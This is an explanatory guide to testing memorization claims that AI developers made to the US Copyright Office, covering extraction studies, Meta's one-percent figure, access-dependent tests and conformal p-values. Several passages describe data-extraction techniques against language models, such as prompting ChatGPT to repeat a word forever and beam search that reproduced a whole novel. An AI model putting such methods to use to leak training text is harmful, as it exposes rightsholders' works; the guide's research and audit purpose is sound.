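# Checking technical claims about AI models made in policy submissions

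## What developers tell regulators about their models, and the terms needed to check it

In August 2023 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright law, opened a public inquiry into generative artificial intelligence. Google, OpenAI and other developers told the Office that their models hold no copies of their training data. In January 2026, as The Atlantic reported in *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026), researchers at Stanford and Yale extracted long passages of books, and nearly the complete text of several, from four commercial models. The magazine treated this as a plain contradiction of what the companies had told the Office. It may well be one, but that depends on what counts as a copy, whether "the model" means a file of numbers or the product people type into, and where the words in the output came from.

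### Statements in a consultation

A consultation is a government's request for evidence before it makes a rule or advises a legislature. A submission is any written or oral response. In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), the U.S. Copyright Office invited a round of comments and then a round of replies, both through a public website. It had already held dozens of meetings and four listening sessions with nearly 90 participants. The Office wanted "factual information and views", according to its announcement, *Copyright Office Issues Notice of Inquiry on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), so the record mixes the two.

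The Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments for its study of AI. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Stability AI, Anthropic and Google all filed, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023), and so did publishers, record companies, illustrators, librarians and law professors. People do not usually swear to such comments, nobody cross-examines the filers, and the agency does not normally get access to the model to test their claims. Some statements are made even less formally. In May 2024, two OpenAI executives met fourteen members of the Office's staff for half an hour, and the public account of what they said is OpenAI's own letter, *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024).

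The limited checking of developers' claims comes mostly from their opponents. The Association of American Publishers (2023) attacked "flawed and inaccurate assertions" by technology companies in its reply, but it is also an interested party, and its reply is not a measurement. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), limited its analysis to publicly available information and recorded that commenters disagreed about how much models retain. Scholars can also be interested parties. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, disclose that Mark Lemley has represented developers in at least three of the lawsuits they discuss.

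### Training, weights and tokens

The Copyright Office's report starts from a toy model that predicts a company's sales from its advertising budget:

sales = a × advertising + b

Someone guesses a = 2 and b = 5,000, compares the predictions with past sales, and adjusts the two numbers until the errors shrink, perhaps ending at a = 50 and b = 7,500. Those two numbers are the model's weights, which are set by training and determine what it outputs. A language model is a far larger function with billions of weights, which start out random.

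Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The Atlantic gives the example of "hello, my friend" split into *he*, *llo*, *my*, *fri* and *end*. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) quotes a count in which fifty tokens averaged about 25 words in the training data of the model GPT-Neo.

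The basic training task is to predict the next token. For example, a sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token, "people", slightly more likely after those words. It repeats this for the rest of the passage and then for other passages, some of which begin the same way but continue differently. Developers want the model to generalize, which means predicting text that was not in its training data. But the procedure does not seem to restrict the model to abstract regularities, as the Copyright Office observed, since very specific ones also lower the prediction error.

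A single correct prediction is weak evidence that a model has memorized a text. A model, like a human reader, can complete "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of" with "foolishness" either by recalling Dickens or by recognizing that the sentence pairs opposites.

### Generating text, one token at a time

The model produces text by taking a prompt and computing a probability for every possible next token. A separate sampling procedure picks one, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. If the procedure always picks the most likely token, the same prompt produces the same text. Most services add some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a passage from the training data on one attempt and something else on the next.

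The chance that a model, given a certain prompt, produces a certain continuation is the generation probability of that continuation. It is a product. For a prompt x and a continuation of n tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ:

P(y₁…yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, so general knowledge of English is little help in predicting its words. Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 on it in work that the Copyright Office cites. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and each later word more than 90%. If words are sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, the chance of getting the whole sentence from its first word is over 0.2 × 0.9³, or better than one in seven.

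The chance that a model will produce a particular passage falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If each token of a 50-token passage has a 50% chance, the whole passage has about one chance in a quadrillion. At 99% per token, it has about a 60% chance. So a model with a real chance of producing a particular long passage must have memorized nearly every token of it, unless the text is something anyone could continue, such as a count from one to fifty.

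### How weights can hold a passage without a file

A computer stores each photograph in its own part of the disk and keeps an index of where it is. Cooper and Grimmelmann explain that in a model, one weight can contribute to many things the model has learned, and whatever encodes a given passage may be spread across a great many weights. A developer who tells a regulator that the model contains no library of texts is right in the limited sense that the weights have no separate, indexed place for each text.

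Weights can still contain texts, even though nobody can read the texts in the numbers. A JPEG file is also a long list of numbers in which nobody can see a face, but people sensibly say it contains a photograph because software can recover the photograph from it. Weights do record only patterns or statistical relationships, as developers often add, but a pattern can be as specific as one likes. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of a Douglas Adams novel. A model with enough patterns of this kind contains the novel.

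Some commenters argued from file size. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the image model Stable Diffusion takes up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set contains around 80,000 gigabytes of images. This is a good argument that the model doesn't hold all of its training images, but it could still hold some of them. The other side also overstates its case. The Atlantic describes a language model as essentially a huge database of contexts and likely next tokens, but a language model doesn't have entries that someone can list, search and delete one by one, as a database does.

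### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Cooper and Grimmelmann separate three words that submissions tend to run together.

- Memorization is a fact about the weights. A model has memorized a specific piece of training data if it is possible, by any means, to reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it.
- Regurgitation is an event: the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user was after one.
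- Extraction is regurgitation on purpose. The user sets out to get the copy, and succeeds.

The distinction matters in disputes. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it presented examples of GPT-4 continuing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had apparently either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. If so, the episode was extraction, and OpenAI's reply is relevant to how often ordinary users would see such text, but not to whether the weights had memorized the articles.

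Extraction counts as evidence of memorization only when the output contains training text that the prompt did not supply. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that with a precise enough prompt one can "find" a newspaper article in the dimensions of a toothpick. He was mocking the lawsuit, but a prompt can indeed contain the answer. Cooper and Grimmelmann typed in the first few phrases of the opening monologue of a *Star Trek* series and asked ChatGPT to repeat them. It repeated those phrases and added no more of the monologue. It did equally well with a parody they had just written, so the exercise showed nothing about memorization.

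Resemblance alone also doesn't show that a model memorized an image. Prompted with the name Ann Graham Lotz, Stable Diffusion produced a grainy but unmistakable version of a particular photograph from its training set, which is memorization. Another image model drew Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, an English town. No such picture existed to copy, so the model was combining things it had learned, though the film studio might still object on other grounds.

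Regurgitation shows that a model has memorized something, but a failure to extract it shows only that one method failed. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which permanently withholds one page in ten from its search previews even though its database holds complete scans. Similarly, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it emit training text that was already in the model. Firm proof that a model has not memorized an item is available mainly when the item was never in its training data.

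"Near-exact" and "substantial" have no agreed thresholds. Researchers often use a verbatim match of 50 tokens, partly for convenience and partly on principle. "Copy" is also a legal term. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is, in the copyright sense, a copy of whatever it has memorized. Lemley and the same Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. A developer who denies holding copies could therefore be making a technical claim or a legal one.

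### The model and the service around it

Almost everyone uses a model through a commercial service, meaning a product or programming interface in which the developer has surrounded the weights with other software. Hidden instructions steer the model's behavior. Filters block some prompts before they reach the model and some outputs before they reach the user. Many services also run web searches and add the results to the prompt, so the model can use recent articles when it answers.

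An investigator can't tell from a service's output alone what the underlying model has memorized. A service may refuse to print a song lyric because a filter blocks it, even though the model has memorized the lyric perfectly. It may also print a news article word for word because it has just fetched the article from the web, even though none of the text is stored in the model's weights.

Developers also differ in whether they release their models' weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private and offer access through services. Meta, Microsoft and Google have released some open-weight models. Anyone can download and examine the weights of these models, and run them without the developer's filters. When a submission refers to "our models", it is often unclear whether their weights are public.

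### Three families of claims

The technical statements that matter most here concern memorization, traceability or feasibility, and they call for different evidence.

Memorization claims are about what a model's weights contain. The clearest example is Google's statement that the model contains no copy of the training data. In its reply comments, OpenAI conceded that models memorize on rare occasions and called this a bug. OpenAI's claim is more plausible but harder to check, because checking "rare" requires a count and a denominator.

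Traceability claims concern the link between an output and particular training items. A developer might say that nobody can tell which songs a generated tune draws on, so nobody could determine which songwriters to pay if payment were required. The law professor Matthew Sag has made a milder version of the point, describing the link between training works and outputs as highly attenuated. This has some support, because different training items affect many of the same weights. But even though the model contains no index of its sources, researchers in training data attribution can still try to estimate from outside the model how much a given work influenced a given output.

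Feasibility claims are about what a developer could do if the law required it. At the 2024 meeting, OpenAI told the Copyright Office that it was "not feasible" to get the necessary quantity of training data through partnerships with rightsholders. Whether that is true depends on prices, engineering, and how much data is "necessary" for a model of a given quality, so inspecting a model's weights would not settle it.

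### What only the developer can see

A developer can normally consult its training data records. It has the weights, so it can compute the generation probability of any passage with the filters off. It also knows what the filters block and how often, and it can compare versions of a model trained in different ways. Researchers studying an open-weight model get the weights and the probabilities but often not the training data, while those studying a commercial service may get little beyond the outputs.

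Outsiders who can't see a model's training data have to use substitutes for it. To check whether text from ChatGPT came from its training data, a team led by researchers at Google DeepMind assembled nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for matches, assuming that OpenAI had trained on much the same material. Developers could publish their own figures on how much their models memorize, but Cooper and Grimmelmann found that they rarely, if ever, do; the only exception they knew of was Google's figures for an older model, PaLM. Several researchers told The Atlantic that company lawyers had censored or impeded work on memorization, but none would describe a case on the record, so this remains an allegation.

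Even a model's developers can't read a list of memorized passages from its weights. They have to test for them passage by passage. If a company tells a regulator that its model holds no copies, the regulator can't tell from that statement alone whether the company ran such a test across its training data or is reasoning from a general picture of how language models work.

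## Turning a submission into a claim that can be tested

Most sentences in a submission need rewriting so that some possible result would prove them wrong. For example, "The models do not store copies" may be true if it describes how a computer lays out a model's weights, but false if it means that people cannot get copies back out of them.

1. Find the exact sentence, in the original filing if possible, and ask what source supports it.
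2. Decide whether it is a definition, a measurement, a forecast or a cost estimate.
3. Fix the object: the weights, the model as it generates text, or the commercial service around it.
4. Fix the quantity: no memorization at all, an average rate, or an amount for a specific work.
5. Fix the user and the model version.
6. Write down the result that would refute the claim.
7. Choose a test that the available access allows.

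A regulator can do the first six steps without touching a model, and some claims don't survive the first.

### Finding the sentence and sorting it

People lose qualifiers when they quote at second hand. In the main text of its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office wrote that Meta had cited a study finding a memorization rate of "approximately one percent" in one model. The Office's footnote gives the study's figure as "at least 1%". That figure is a minimum rather than an estimate, so a reader who stops at the main text will test the wrong claim.

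Many sentences that look like findings are definitions. The Association of American Publishers, in its *Reply Comments* (2023), collected passages from eleven submissions, most of them arguing that training extracts facts or statistical patterns, not expression. The Authors Guild (2023) answered that written expression consists of exactly those relationships between words. The two sides largely agree about what the software does but disagree about what to call it, and no experiment on a model will settle that disagreement.

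Statements of purpose are also hard to refute. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told the Office that the purpose of training "is not to store" copyrightable content. The statement could be sincere even if a model had memorized a novel.

Forecasts are easier to test, at least when they include a date. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI told the Office that it planned to launch Media Manager, a tool for copyright owners to control the use of their works in training, in early 2025. Testing that forecast only required checking whether the tool had launched by then. Cost estimates have to be checked against prices and contracts, because examining a model's weights can't settle them. For example, Meta wrote that "it would be impossible for any market to develop" that could license all the data its models need, as The Decoder reported in *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend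 AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*, while the Authors Guild called licensing "eminently feasible".

What remains is the measurements, including the ones that come without a number, such as "rare".

### Fixing the object, the quantity, the user and the version

Arguments about copies often conflate the training dataset with the trained model. Google conceded in its filing that training involves making copies, so its denial can only concern the finished model. Rightsholders also conflate the two. The News/Media Alliance (2023), which represents publishers, repeated a New York Times finding that the newspaper's content made up 1.2% of a recreated version of WebText, the dataset behind OpenAI's GPT-2. That figure describes the recreated dataset and doesn't measure how much of the newspaper's text the model retained.

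The quantity matters because an average can hide large differences between books. Suppose a model has memorized two of 200 equally long books in full and nothing from the others. Its average rate is 1%, although the rate for each book is either 100% or 0%. Real models can be nearly as uneven. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorized most of the books, by their measure. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel almost entirely. They point out that earlier research mostly reported averages, whereas copyright law generally concerns specific works.

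The assumed user can change the answer just as much. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted a model with six billion weights using passages from its own training data, in a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. The model completed 33% of the passages word for word when given 50 tokens of prompt, and 65% when given 450. A developer who calls regurgitation rare may be thinking only of users who type a question, not those who paste in a long extract. The claim may be wrong even for users who only type questions. Universal Music told the Copyright Office that it and other music publishers had identified 500 instances in which asking Anthropic's model for the lyrics of a popular song produced a nearly identical copy.

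The claim has to name the model version because results don't carry over from one model to the next. In the same study by Carlini and colleagues, the share of passages memorized rose by 19 percentage points with a tenfold increase in model size, again in the sample weighted toward repeated text. A developer's 2023 statement about "our models" is therefore weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

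### Matching the test to the access

The restated claim determines what evidence would be enough, and the investigator's access determines whether anyone can get it.

| Access | Test | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Enter the opening of a text and compare the output with the original | That a service can reproduce a particular passage | A filter can hide memorized text, and a web search can supply text the model never memorized |
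| Token probabilities | Compute the generation probability of a chosen passage | How readily a model produces parts of a specific work, without thousands of attempts | The result covers only the works and prompts that someone tests |
| Weights | Run the model without the developer's filters, vary the prompts and compare versions | What the model does apart from the service | Nobody can read a list of memorized passages from the weights |
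| Weights and a searchable training set | Test a random sample of the training text, and search the set for matches to outputs | An average rate, and whether and how often a text was in the training data | Outsiders rarely have the data |
| Retraining | Train versions with and without an item and compare them | What difference the item made | The cost is usually prohibitive for a large model |

A claim that a model has memorized none of its training data is the easiest kind to refute, because one long, distinctive passage reproduced from that data is enough, and testers may find one using the model's outputs alone. It is also nearly impossible to confirm. Testing a claim about the average rate of memorization takes a random sample of the training data, which usually requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

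Even with full access, some tests require too much computation to be practical. Carlini and colleagues had the weights and the training set, but they calculated that testing every passage would have taken a single graphics processor more than 30 years, so they tested a sample. They also rejected definitions of memorization that depend on retraining, because some would have required training hundreds or thousands of models.

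### "There is no copy of the training data"

Google told the Copyright Office that there is "no copy of the training data" in the model, "whether text, images, or other formats". OpenAI wrote that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from" and attributed the contrary view to a common misperception of the technology. It said model weights are just "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships among tokens.

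The best reading of Google's sentence is that the model contains no complete copy of the training dataset and no folder of individual files. That is true, and worth telling an official who mistakenly thinks a chatbot looks up documents in a library. OpenAI's sentence corrects the same mistake.

The claim fails if it means that no individual work, or substantial part of one, is in the model. A testable version would be: "No method can recover from this model's weights a passage of 50 or more tokens of distinctive training text that the prompt did not supply." Recovering one such passage would refute it. If Google meant generative models in general, Cooper and colleagues refuted the claim by recovering a nearly complete *Harry Potter* from a Meta model. If Google meant only its own models, it had already published memorization figures for one of them, PaLM, as Cooper and Grimmelmann noted.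 A regulator could reasonably ask Google how those figures fit with its filing.

The description of a model as "large strings of numbers" can't be refuted, since it is just as true of a JPEG, so it gives a regulator no evidence either way. The U.S. Copyright Office observed that AI researchers have long described language models as storing and retrieving knowledge, and that they call what the weights hold "parametric" memory.

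The companies may have intended only the narrower reading. But they were writing to an agency that wanted to know whether models retain copyrighted works, and on that reading they didn't answer the question.

### "A bug, not a feature"

OpenAI also takes a more careful position in its filings. It called memorization "a bug to be corrected, rather than a feature to be pursued" one page after denying that models store copies, according to the News/Media Alliance's page references. In its reply comments, OpenAI said that a model can "on rare occasions" output a verbatim excerpt of training data when someone prompts it with a different portion of that data. It again called this "a bug, not a feature", and added that developers work both to prevent memorization and to block the resulting output. When The New York Times sued, OpenAI publicly called regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was "working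 to drive to zero" (Insurance Journal, 2024).

This is best read as a statement about aims, and there is evidence that developers can act on those aims. Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on the original data with models trained after repeated passages were removed. The model trained on the cleaned data had memorized an average of 1.2% of the passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original data. The cleaning did not help with passages repeated more than about 100 times, probably because it missed some near-duplicates.

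The claim may be too simple even as a statement about aims. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that models are most useful when they memorize neither too little nor too much, which would make some memorization desirable.

The testable word in OpenAI's claim is "rare", and it needs a denominator. "Bug" doesn't imply "negligible", since software can have a bug that shows up every day. OpenAI might mean the share of training passages that the model has memorized, the share of ordinary conversations in which a user receives a memorized passage, or the share of deliberate extraction attempts that succeed. These could differ by orders of magnitude. OpenAI would have to sample its training data to check the first and its service logs to check the second. A testable version of the claim would be: "In a random sample of one million conversations with this version of ChatGPT, with web search off, fewer than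 100 contained 50 or more consecutive tokens of training text that the user had not supplied." The numbers are only examples, and OpenAI could pick its own.

### What Meta's one percent means

Meta's figure can be checked because it has a source. It comes from Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google Research, and concerns GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion weights. GPT-J's developers trained it on the Pile, which *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) describes as 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including books, computer code, court opinions and web pages.

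The researchers drew 100,000 random sequences from the Pile, between 100 and 1,000 tokens long. They gave GPT-J all but the last 50 tokens of each and had it continue with the most likely token at every step. A sequence counted as extractable only if all 50 tokens matched. On the longest sequences, GPT-J succeeded 7% of the time. Some text is easy for any model to continue, so they ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, whose developers had not trained it on the Pile. It succeeded 2% of the time. They estimated from these results that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from GPT-J but not from GPT-2 XL.

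In that dataset 50 tokens average 127 characters, or about 25 words. If each character takes up one byte, the scale of 1% works out roughly as follows:

825 gibibytes ≈ 886 billion characters

886 billion ÷ 127 ≈ 7 billion stretches of 50 tokens

1% of 7 billion ≈ 70 million stretches

The total is about 1.75 billion words. Much of it may be of little interest to copyright owners, since text that models of every size had memorized included a lot of code and standard software licenses. The total also includes repeats, so a license that appears thousands of times in the Pile is counted thousands of times.

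The U.S. Copyright Office warned that even one percent may not be trivial at this scale, and noted that the Pile has over 200 million documents. Multiplying the two doesn't show that GPT-J memorized two million documents, because the study sampled stretches of text, and documents vary enormously in length. The average document in the Pile has only about 33 stretches of 50 tokens. Books3, the Pile's collection of pirated books, has 196,640 documents, which make up about 0.1% of the Pile's documents but about 12% of its text.

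The 70 million stretches could be distributed across documents in very different ways. If they filled whole books of average length, they would make up about 16,000 books, or less than 0.01% of the Pile's documents. If each were in a different document, a third of all the documents would contain a memorized stretch. Neither extreme is realistic, but the 1% figure is compatible with both. To find out how many documents a model has memorized, someone has to decide how much of a document the model must reproduce for it to count, and then sample documents.

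The figure has other weaknesses as support for the view that memorization is rare. It is a lower bound, because the test missed near-exact copies and outputs that matched some other part of the training data. When the researchers searched the whole Pile for matches, the success rate for passages repeated 100 times rose from 15.8% to 32.6%. GPT-J was also small, and larger models memorized more. According to the study, the largest models of the day already had more than 200 times as many weights.

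The same study contains better evidence for Meta. It tested OPT, a family of Meta's own models, and found memorization rates orders of magnitude lower than for comparable models trained on the Pile. Even an OPT model with 66 billion weights had memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest comparison model, which had 125 million. The researchers couldn't tell whether Meta's careful data preparation explained the difference. OPT's training data overlapped with the Pile but wasn't identical to it, so OPT may not have been trained on some of the text used in the test. Llama 3.1 70B's memorization of *Harry Potter* shows that OPT's low rate did not carry over to every later Meta model. Meta has the weights and training data for its own models and could have given the Office a memorization rate for one of them.

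### The same treatment for rightsholders

The Authors Guild told the Copyright Office that using language models "clearly demonstrates" that they memorized texts. It listed three kinds of evidence: identical passages, accurate paraphrases, and details such as character names, settings and story lines. Only identical passages are good evidence that a model memorized a book's text. A model could learn the plot and characters of a well-known novel from reviews, study guides and fan sites without training on the novel. Even an identical passage could be a famous quotation that appears on many websites.

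A testable version of the claim that a model has memorized a book would name the book and the model version, and use passages that people rarely quote. It would predict that, with web search off and given the first 50 tokens of each passage, the model produces the next 50 far more often than it does for a matched control (similar text that it cannot have seen in training). If the model did no better on the book than on the control, the test would provide no evidence of memorization, though a longer prompt might still find some.

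The News/Media Alliance wrote that language models are "infested and overrun" by the bugs that OpenAI calls rare. Its examples, including reproduced news articles and training text extracted from ChatGPT, are real and refute a claim of no memorization. But they don't show how often memorization happens, so "overrun" lacks a denominator, as "rare" does. The Alliance also cited the "reversal curse", in which GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when asked about her. This is a striking failure to generalize, but a model can fail to reverse a fact without having memorized anyone's wording.

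### Asking for the source

The easiest way to test a claim is to ask which research supports it. In written evidence to the House of Lords, Andreessen Horowitz addressed the complaint that AI models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can follow the logic behind their conclusions. It claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm had also put this sentence in a 2023 letter to President Biden, which well-known technologists signed, but it did not say which advancements it meant.

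The firm was right only in the weak sense that anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect every number in it. The complaint was about the logic behind a model's conclusions, and a person can see billions of numbers while understanding little of what they do.

The people best placed to name a source for the statement did not name one. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he "hadn't proofread" it and called the sentence "clearly incorrect". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, conceded when pressed that it wasn't true. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, collects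 these responses and adds that, as far as its writers know, nobody corrected the record with either government. The site accompanies a book warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, so its writers are hardly neutral, but the admissions came from two people who had backed the claim.

Interpretability had made some progress by the end of 2024. For example, the research lab Transluce investigated why a small Llama model said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each part of the model, and trained another AI to summarize the results in English. While the model was answering, some of its most active parts were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly.

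This explained one error in one small model. *If Anyone Builds It* compares interpretability with what engineers understood about Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Those engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant. The book puts interpretability at less than a thousandth of that understanding, though it says this figure was not calculated. It covers work up to early 2025, so it can't rule out a later breakthrough. In late 2026, a company claiming that a breakthrough had "resolved" the black-box problem would still need to name the research and the model. It would also need to show that researchers can explain the model's conclusions in general, including ones they did not choose for the demonstration.

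## Testing memorization claims when the model's weights are available

Anyone who has a language model's weights can compute the chance that it will continue a passage with the author's exact words, without generating any text. Outsiders can therefore check memorization claims most easily for open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama family. To test a private model, they have to work from its outputs, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues did in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026).

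### Scoring one passage

The tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from the text in question, using the first 50 as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. The tester then runs all 100 tokens through the model once, records the probability the model assigns to each target token, and multiplies those 50 probabilities to get the target's generation probability, P. This involves no sampling, so a passage with a one-in-a-billion chance of being generated takes no longer to score than one the model produces every time.

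A generation probability can be turned into a number of attempts. The chance of seeing the target at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − P)

or roughly 3 ÷ P when P is small. The table assumes, for simplicity, that every token in the target has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the target |
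|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.8 | 0.000014 | 210,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a quadrillion | 3.4 quadrillion |

At 0.5 per token the passage is out of reach. Someone making a thousand attempts a second would need more than 100,000 years.

These figures assume that the software draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. They don't apply if the software always picks the most likely token. For example, random sampling will practically never produce a passage in which every token has a probability of 0.51. But a token with a probability above 0.5 must be the most likely one, so software that always picks the most likely token will produce that passage on the first try. A developer who says that users would need quadrillions of attempts should say which method of picking tokens that figure assumes.

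The target is 50 tokens long because that is the usual minimum for a match. Fifty tokens is about 37 words in ordinary prose but fewer in the Pile, which includes computer code.

### From one passage to a whole book

In their study of 200 books and 14 open-weight models, Cooper and colleagues ran this test along the full length of each book. They scored the first 100 tokens, moved ten characters forward, scored the 100 tokens from that point, and continued to the end. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages. They used overlapping passages because outsiders usually don't know where the developer's software cut a book into pieces for training, and trying many starting points gives the best chance of finding what the model has memorized.

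The researchers counted a target as extracted if its generation probability was at least 0.1%, which works out to about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters in at least one extracted target. The study's roughly 3,000 runs took the equivalent of 394 days on one graphics processor, or about three hours per run. A regulator could realistically test a few dozen disputed books this way.

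A model's average memorization rate is a poor guide to how much of a particular book it has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3, but its coverage of the first *Harry Potter* novel was about 96%. By contrast, coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data, was below 0.4% for every model in the study, even at a cutoff of 1%. Coverage tends to be higher than the average rate because a character counts if any of many overlapping targets succeeds, but that can't explain the gap between 0.6% and 96%.

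Coverage also depends on the cutoff, which is the minimum generation probability a target needs to count. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* is 91% with a 1% cutoff and 43% with a 50% cutoff, so anyone who quotes a coverage figure has to give the cutoff as well.

How much of a book is memorized depends on the model as well as the book. Pythia 12B's training data also included Books3, but at the 1% cutoff its coverage of *Harry Potter* was only 0.4%. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two Chinese models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, covered 4% and 6%. *The Alchemist* was one of 100 books that the researchers drew at random. They chose another 100 by hand, deliberately including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. The share of the 200 books that a model has memorized is therefore not an estimate for Books3 as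 a whole.

High coverage doesn't show that a user could get the whole book, because the tester keeps feeding in the book's own text as prompts. The researchers tested separately whether a model could generate a whole book, using *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a method that keeps several of the likeliest continuations at each step and returns the best one at the end. Their software repeatedly fed the output back in as the next prompt. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The model did get a little help, since the researchers tried a handful of settings and the software inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model would have ended the text. Even so, the result is a counterexample to any claim that a language model can't reproduce a whole book. The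 researchers describe it as an extreme case, and the models they tested memorized far less of most of the other books.

### Why a match needs a control

A passage can also have a high generation probability because it is easy to guess. Running the same test on matched controls distinguishes this from memorization.

The 200-book study included two checks of this kind. One used Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. In the test on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, only four short stretches passed the cutoff. All were famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, that very likely appeared elsewhere in Phi 4's training data. The other check used Llama models on books from 2025, published after the models were trained. For one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful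 Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotes passed. With longer prompts, the highest-scoring of the about 62,000 other passages was still around 13 orders of magnitude below the cutoff.

This suggests that the 0.1% cutoff is very cautious and that the study undercounts memorization, but it doesn't establish where the cutoff should be. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turns the informal check into a rule for setting the cutoff.

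They first ran Cooper and Grimmelmann's *Star Trek* exercise on a larger scale. They told a chat version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, to repeat passages word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages that were not in that data.

One published method for testing memorization searches for a string of gibberish that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and reports memorization if the gibberish is shorter than the sentence. Using a slightly relaxed standard of success, researchers got Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take, with a 14-token prompt for a 17-token sentence. They then found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. Llama 2 may well have memorized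 Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that it did, because it also succeeds with a remark the model couldn't have seen in training.

A good control comes from the same kind of source as the passage under test, has the same format and length, and goes through the same procedure. Then anything that raises scores regardless of training, such as a leading prompt or a predictable style, should raise the controls' scores too.

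### Choosing a false-positive rate

Suppose a tester has one passage from an old encyclopedia article and 999 controls from articles written after the model's training ended. The tester scores all 1,000 in the same way and computes what statisticians call a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) ÷ (1 + number of controls)

If no control scores as high as the passage, p is 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.001. If four do, p is 0.005. If 300 do, p is 0.301, and the tester has no grounds for saying that the model memorized the passage.

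If the model had never seen the passage, the passage's score would be another draw from the same distribution as the controls' scores. It would be equally likely to land at any rank from 1 to 1,000, so its chance of landing in the top ten would be 1%. A tester who reports memorization only when p is 0.01 or less, meaning that the passage beats the tenth-highest control, therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 1%. This limit holds whatever the shape of the distribution, which makes it hard for an opposing expert to attack the statistics.

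The number of controls limits how strong a claim can be. With 999 controls, the lowest false-positive rate a tester can guarantee is 0.1%. The guarantee applies to one passage at a time, so someone who tests 1,000 unseen passages at the 1% level should expect about ten false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, a tester with 999 controls could test at most 50 passages at the 0.1% level. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn, so the rate for a particular set can be somewhat higher. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate stays under 0.18% for 95% of possible sets.

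An opposing expert can more easily challenge the choice of controls. If the controls are harder to predict than the passage under test, the passage will look memorized even if it isn't. A rightsholder's expert could get that result by using experimental poetry as the controls for a formulaic thriller. If some controls quote older text that the model has seen, the model will predict them too well and the test will miss real memorization, which would suit a developer. Before looking at the p-values, a regulator should ask how each side chose its controls.

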